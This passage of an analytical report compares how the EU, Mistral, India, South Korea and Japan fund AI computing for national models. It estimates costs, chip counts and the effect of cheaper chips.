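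The results are impressive for so little hardware. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the model scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with the Chinese GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The preview of Large 4 had scored only 28 percent, and Mistral attributes the improvement to three more weeks of reinforcement learning. If three weeks of extra training can add 13 points, the shortage of computing power is probably weakening Mistral's models considerably.

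But coding is one of the model's strengths. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Large 4 came tenth of 23 models on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, behind the leading Chinese open models as well as the closed frontier. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so Mistral must be more than four months behind the closed frontier overall. Maier also questions Large 4's most striking result, the top score on a test of reproducing and repairing software vulnerabilities. Several closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task, so it partly measures what developers allow their models to do.

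Mistral is therefore a fairly good fast follower, but staying one is difficult. If the cost of following triples every year, as in the earlier example, research compute will cost $1.8 billion in 2027 and $5.4 billion in 2028. The whole €3 billion is about $3.4 billion, which Anthropic spends on computing in about a month. It would run out in the spring of 2028 even if Mistral spent nothing on salaries or customers.

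### Connections and electricity prices

Europe's established data centre regions have some of the longest queues for power. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that new data centres in hubs such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity, the grid operator has largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin.

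The gigafactories don't have to go there. Each needs at most about 50 MW at opening, according to the tender's guide figures, but it needs that power within 18 months of signing. A consortium joining a seven-year queue for a grid connection would miss that deadline, so bidders will have to offer sites that already have power or a firm date for it. This requirement is sensible, but it may favour companies that reserved connections early over those with the best plans for using them. Expansion to 120 or 150 MW could still be slow if the grid operator has promised only the power needed at opening.

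The EU as a whole has enough electricity for the seven sites. At their minimum size, they would use about 6.6 TWh a year, roughly 0.25% of the EU's electricity.

Electricity prices are a burden but not a decisive one, since paying the EU's average industrial price instead of the American one would use up only about a quarter of what half-price chips save. Electricity costs much less in Sweden and Finland than in Germany, so the cheapest way to lower the bill is to build where power is cheap, if the governments funding the project will accept a site in another country.

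### Eighteen signatures

Member states may not easily accept putting the chips in one place. Eighteen had signed the joint procurement agreement when the tender opened. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was not among them. Each state's support goes to a site on its own territory, and if a project has full-size sites in two countries, the EU splits its purchases equally between them. These rules make national support easier to win, but they spread the chips over several countries, and a frontier run would need them in one place. Sedlák writes in *Sliby vs. realita* that bureaucracy is still holding up a planned bid in the Czech Republic.

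The draft selection criteria show that Europe has little experience to build on. Under the criteria in the June slides, bidders would need to have built and operated AI infrastructure of at least 5 MW. A large gigafactory would be 30 times that size. A much higher minimum would probably have left too few European bidders.

European researchers can also join an American company without leaving Europe, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in the EU. In Zurich, just outside the EU, OpenAI hired three Google DeepMind researchers to start an office in late 2024, and Meta had hired all three away by the following summer. The EU's €500 million programme to attract scientists from abroad covers every field for three years, so it can do little to help European laboratories compete with such offers. Mistral can offer shares, and its valuation makes them more tempting, but a public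 project like OpenEuroLLM can't.

### The case for optimism

The EU's weaknesses are mostly organisational, and governments can change those faster than they can create wealth or expertise. EU households saved €1.39 trillion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. All seven gigafactories would cost about 2 percent of the EU figure. Much of what EU households save goes into bank deposits or American shares, and a better European capital market could steer more of it towards companies like Mistral.

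The EU's universities are good enough. Mistral's three founders all studied at French universities, and within four years the company matched the best Chinese open models in coding, using a 10 MW cluster. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, chose Paris for a new company that raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

ASML gives Europe bargaining power that no Gulf state has, because no other company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But withholding the machines would hurt Europe too, so Europe can use ASML more effectively to keep its access to chips than to get more of them.

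France also has an unusually strong electricity supply. Its net exports were 89 TWh in 2024, mostly thanks to its nuclear power stations. That is more than 12 times what a one-gigawatt AI site uses in a year. This supply has attracted private investors. The campus near Paris that MGX is backing, with Mistral and Nvidia among its partners, is supposed to reach 1.4 GW, 50% more than all seven gigafactories combined. If it opens on time and Mistral gets a large share of it, Europe's best chance of following the frontier will depend more on that site than on the tender.

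### What half-price chips would change

Half-price chips would cut the cost of the seven minimum-size gigafactories from about €31 billion to €25 billion. The consortia wouldn't keep all of that saving, because cheaper equipment would also lower the amount the EU can pay under its 17 percent ceiling. If member states matched the EU's payments exactly, the public contribution would fall by about €2 billion, and private investors would have about €4 billion less to find. That could rescue a consortium whose lenders were undecided, but it wouldn't make a parliament vote sooner or persuade two countries to put their chips in the same building.

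The tender requires bidders to offer a price for computing time that covers the whole contract. In the expansion phase, the price per unit of performance may not rise above that level, but it doesn't have to fall. If chips became cheaper after the contracts were signed, the operators could keep the difference, and a European laboratory would get no more computing time for its money.

Mistral would gain more directly, because it buys its own chips and money is probably its main constraint. Its loan works out at about $60,000 per GPU, so it probably also covers servers and networking. If the chips themselves cost $16,000 instead of $32,000, the same loan would buy about 18,800 GPUs instead of 13,800. These would equal roughly 47,000 H100s, just enough for the smallest year-long programme built around a 10^26 run. But at HUMAIN's 2.3 kW per chip, they would draw about 43 MW, and the site near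 Paris has only 44 MW, some of which is probably needed for cooling. Mistral would have to store several thousand of the extra chips until its Swedish site opened.

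## Apply the test to India, with South Korea and Japan for comparison

India has already tried something close to cheaper chips. Its government rents AI computing to Indian developers for less than they would probably pay if Nvidia's chips were free. In October 2026, an official admitted that too few developers were using it.

### ₹65 an hour

India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, according to the Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. A crore is ten million, so this is about $1.15 billion over five years at 90 rupees to the dollar. Private cloud companies bid to supply most of the chips, and the lowest bid sets the price for each type. The state pays part of the cost for projects it approves. In March 2026, a minister told parliament that the mission had 38,231 chips on offer at about ₹65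 an hour (*IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026).

That is about $0.72. The average bid was ₹115.85, which the IT minister contrasted with a world price of $2.50 to $3, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The earlier example of a cloud company that spends $1.50 an hour on a chip and rents it out for $2 gives a sense of how large the Indian discount is:

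| | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Example at today's chip prices | $2.00 |
| Example with half-price chips | $1.69 |
| Example with free chips | $1.37 |
| Average Indian bid | $1.29 |
| Subsidised Indian price | $0.72 |

The Indian prices are averages that include chips weaker than an H100. The lowest bid for an H100 was around ₹140, or $1.56. If the state covers its average share of that, the user pays about $0.88, still well below the free-chip price.

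By August the mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips could supply those hours in ten days. The total probably leaves out time on chips set aside for national models, since the mission promised one developer, Sarvam, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. Some of the 38,231 chips may also not be running yet. In June 2025, suppliers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then (Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*). But even with Sarvam's hours added and only half the chips running, the mission could supply the full total in two months.

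Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying there is "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The official didn't explain why. Slow approvals could contribute, and a laboratory that needs thousands of connected chips can't use a few hundred from each of several suppliers. The most likely explanation is that few teams in India can use so much computing power. Price is hardly the problem, since developers leave chips idle even at a third of the world rate.

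The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. It also announced 20,000 extra chips in February, according to Elets eGov, a trade publication, and the current bidding round covers 10,000. To reassure bidders, the state will buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive. Paying the average bid for every hour would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the mission's original budget, and the chips may again sit idle.

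### Sarvam, BharatGen and the rest

PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that more than 500 teams applied for support to build national models and that the mission chose 12 in its first two phases. By August it had 20 proposals, of which 12 were for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight were for small language models. Finished work includes a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI.

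Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, has built the largest of the language models. An earlier Sarvam model adapted one of Mistral's, but in February 2026 it launched two that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. They are meant to work in India's 22 official languages as well as English. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger one uses about 10 billion at a time, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens:

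6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4×10^23 FLOP

That is less than 1 percent of the 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier, and about a ninth of what Switzerland's Apertus used. At 30 percent utilisation, the chips promised to Sarvam could have done about 25 times as much computation as the model used, so a lack of computing power probably wasn't why the model was small. Sarvam also had a good reason to keep it small, because a model with few active parameters is cheap to run for hundreds of millions of people. At the launch, one of Sarvam's founders said the model beat DeepSeek's R1, which was then 13 months old, on most benchmarks.

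BharatGen is a group of universities led by IIT Bombay. The mission awarded it ₹988.6 crore, about $110 million, to build models of up to a trillion parameters. Its main language model so far has 17 billion parameters and covers India's 22 official languages.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the state is subsidising the wrong input. Computing takes more than 40 percent of the mission's budget. Sahdev says its price falls without public help, while nobody else will pay to record India's hundreds of languages. Sahdev is too confident about the price, since chip rents have risen in 2026, but the case for funding data is stronger. A modest public grant could produce data on Indian speech and dialects that no foreign lab has, though it would do little for a model's mathematics or programming.

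### Enough for a run, too little for a programme

At the lowest Indian bid for an H100, the 94 million chip-hours of a 10^26 run would cost about ₹1,310 crore, or $146 million. That is 13 percent of the mission's budget, so India could afford one run. In its first bidding round alone, the mission signed up 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the similar H200s. Together they could finish the run in nine months if they were all in one place and used for nothing else. But ten companies supply that round's chips, and the mission has hundreds of projects to serve.

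A year-long programme built around the run would need 47,000 to 111,000 H100s. Renting them at the same bid price would cost ₹5,800 crore to ₹13,600 crore. The low estimate is more than half of the mission's five-year budget, and the high one exceeds it. That budget would pay for about 17 days of OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

Money would therefore limit India if it attempted a frontier programme, even though it isn't what limits developers today. Averaged over five years, the budget is $230 million a year, a little more than Z.ai spent on research compute in 2025. But only about $90 million of that is for computing, and India divides it among 20 model developers and a long list of smaller projects. India is spending what would have been a fast follower's budget in 2025 on a broad research programme, which may be a better use of the money for a country with many needs and languages.

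### Whose data centres?

The largest data centres planned in India are for foreign companies. Google is investing $15 billion, 13 times the mission's budget, in a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam. OpenAI has agreed to take 100 MW of data-centre capacity from the Tata group, with an option to grow to 1 GW. In its 2026 budget, the government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

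These projects bring investment, construction work and perhaps cheaper cloud services. They add to Indian training capacity only if Indian developers can outbid customers such as OpenAI to rent the chips. Nearly all of the gigawatts of AI capacity that Indian politicians talk about is hosting. The mission's entire stock would draw about 50 MW if every chip were an H100.

India's peak demand for electricity is around 250 GW, so it has ample power for a 10^26 run. Getting power to a particular place can be harder, because developers have built solar farms in the western deserts faster than grid companies have built lines to carry their output. Export licences aren't currently an obstacle.

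Private capital is plentiful, but little of it goes to model developers. Sarvam launched with $41 million from investors in 2023, which would cover about nine hours of Anthropic's compute spending at its latest rate. In February 2026, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each promised to invest around $100 billion, mainly in data centres and the energy to run them. Their choice is understandable because a data centre earns rent from the day it opens.

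India may find experienced people harder to get than chips. Only about a fifth of the leading researchers who took their first degrees in India were working there in 2022, according to MacroPolo. Ashish Vaswani, who is listed first on the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, studied engineering in eastern India and runs a company in San Francisco. India has tens of thousands of capable programmers, but someone has to teach them how to run a large training job. The five-year purchase of chip time could cost about $560 million, and a tenth of that would hire a dozen experienced people for almost a year at the salaries suggested earlier.

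### South Korea's knockout competition

South Korea gives fewer teams more help and eliminates the weakest. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project began in August 2025 with five teams, according to ETRI, a state research institute that was part of one of them. The state supplies chips and data, and judges test the models at the end of each round. The goal was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months.

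In January 2026 the judges dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and the games company NC AI. The ministry then changed its rules and admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill one of the gaps. The second round ended in August, and Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index:

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
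|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif lost for two reasons. The index counted for only 25 of 100 points, which cut Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four, and the judges found its model less useful in practice. The ministry rejected Motif's objection. Artificial Analysis had already looked for signs that teams had trained their models specifically to score well on the test and found none.

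So a competition meant to produce a world-class model removed the team that had come closest. The decision makes some sense if the aim is to get Korean AI into offices and phones, where SK Telecom has customers and Motif has few, but less if the aim is to catch up with the frontier.

The allocations were small. The ministry offered about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) puts the cost of six months' rental at 40 billion won per team, or about $28 million at 1,450 won to the dollar. The 1,000 chips must be per team, because that implies a plausible rent of $6.30 per chip-hour, whereas splitting them among the three teams would imply an implausible $19. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit work as an H100, so in six months at 30 percent utilisation, one team's chips could do about 10^25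 FLOP, a tenth of the compute needed for the run priced earlier.

SK Telecom used its share, and presumably its own chips, to train a second-round model with 688 billion parameters (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*), up from 519 billion in the first round (SK Telecom (2025)). LG also made its model much larger, which one of its research heads said was unavoidable for a team that wants to compete with frontier models. LG still finished last on the index.

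### From 1,000 chips to 4.7 trillion won

By September, South Korea had spent about 200 billion won on the project, as 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) reports. That is roughly $140 million, almost exactly what MiniMax spent in a year on research compute for its own models, but South Korea divided the money among six teams. Officials had begun to doubt this approach and were considering a single large model, according to mt.co.kr's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026).

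Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April had already prompted a review. The second vice minister of South Korea's science ministry, Ryu Je-myung, told 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다*, that companies and experts all thought the nature of the competition had changed and that the existing project was too small to respond. The government now plans a separate frontier project with about 4.7 trillion won ($3.2 billion) of state investment, which it hopes private investors will match. It intends to invite applications in December 2026, once parliament passes the budget, and to choose which applicants to invest in as early as February. The older project will continue with two finalists until the end of 2027.

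Vice minister Ryu told reporters that matching the richest American companies is unrealistic, but that with about 5 trillion won each from the state and investors, South Korea might come close to China's best open models (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, instead describes the aim as surpassing the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Either result would make South Korea a fast follower, about four months behind the best released models if the present gap holds.

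How long the money would last depends on how fast costs grow. The combined $6.5 billion would cover a follower's research compute from 2027 until late 2028 if costs started at $200 million in 2025 and tripled every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that leading-edge costs grow by a factor of between two and three and a half a year. The money would last into early 2030 at the lower rate, but only until mid-2028 at the higher one. None of these estimates includes salaries, and the state has not yet found its private partners or decided whether to create a new company.

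Chips should be easier to find than partners. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips over several years, including up to 50,000 for the government. The three remaining teams' 3,000 chips are 6 percent of that 50,000.

### Japan bets on robots

Japan has chosen one developer, Noetra, and a narrower aim, an AI for robots. Sony, SoftBank, NEC, Preferred Networks and dozens of other firms are helping to set up and run the new company. The government has allocated it ¥387.3 billion, about $2.4 billion, through March 2027 (*Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026)). This allocation covers less than a year and is twice the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

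Noetra plans a 140 MW data centre with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). If each Rubin chip again counts as two GB300s, the site would be equivalent to about 137,500 H100s. It could complete the 10^26 run in 28 days and would be large enough for the programme around it. On paper, Noetra would have about 60 times as much computing power as the South Korean state gives one of its teams.

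It would still need more money. At Epoch AI's price, 140 MW costs about $5.3 billion to build and equip, so the state's allocation covers less than half. Japanese newspapers have reported plans for around ¥1 trillion of support over five years, which would cover the building and the chips but leave little for anything else.

Noetra began full-scale research in July on a model that handles text, images and other kinds of data (Hsiao (2026), in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*). It expects to release a first version by March 2027 and models built for robots in later years, according to 钛媒体's *日本拟采购2.75万颗英伟达Rubin芯片，开发本土机器人AI模型*. HUMAIN's first Rubin systems aren't due until June 2027, so Noetra will probably have to train that first version mostly on other chips.

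Robotics is a sensible choice for Japan. A language model from Tokyo would compete with free ones trained on the same web pages, but rivals have no comparable public record of factory movements to copy. Japanese manufacturers have the machines that could produce such records, and they would also be the customers. The government wants more than 30 percent of a world robot market that it expects to reach ¥60 trillion by 2040. Noetra is much more certain to receive its chips than to receive factory data from companies that compete with each other.

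### Why the results differ

| | India | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money | $1.15 billion over five years | $140 million so far, $3.2 billion planned | $2.4 billion through March 2027 |
| Developers chosen | 20 | 3, soon 2 | 1 |
| Chips | 38,231 of several types, shared | About 1,000 B200s per team | 27,500 Rubins planned |
| Largest language model | 105 billion parameters | 688 billion parameters | None yet from Noetra |

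Cheap chips don't explain South Korea's lead over India. The South Korean government pays about $2.70 for an hour of H100-equivalent computing, well above India's lowest bid of $1.56. South Korean teams didn't get more chips from the state either. India's government promised Sarvam 4,096 H100s, nearly twice what a South Korean team gets in the current round, although LG and SK Telecom can add their own.

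Experience seems to matter more. LG and Naver were training large models in 2021, two years before Sarvam existed, and South Korea's big companies can pay engineers and offer their models to millions of customers. Motif is a partial exception, since it joined late and has a small research staff but still scored highest. All four teams had free chips from the state, yet their scores ranged from 31 to 47, so a team's skill can evidently make a large difference when computing costs every team the same.

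India also had different goals. It asked for speech, video and small models in many languages, which count for little in an index of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For a Tamil speaker who can't read, a good speech model may be more useful than anything South Korea has made. But the index is the fairer test of how close a country is to the frontier.

Half-price chips would help the three governments in proportion to what they plan to buy. India might save about $90 million on its five-year purchase if suppliers passed on the whole cut, but it would still have to find users for the chips. Noetra would save about $1 billion, a significant sum for a company with less than half its building costs covered. South Korea's $6.5 billion would equip about 210 MW instead of 170.

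Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make much of the memory in AI chips. If chips became cheaper because memory did, South Korea would save money on its own data centres but earn less from memory sold for data centres abroad.
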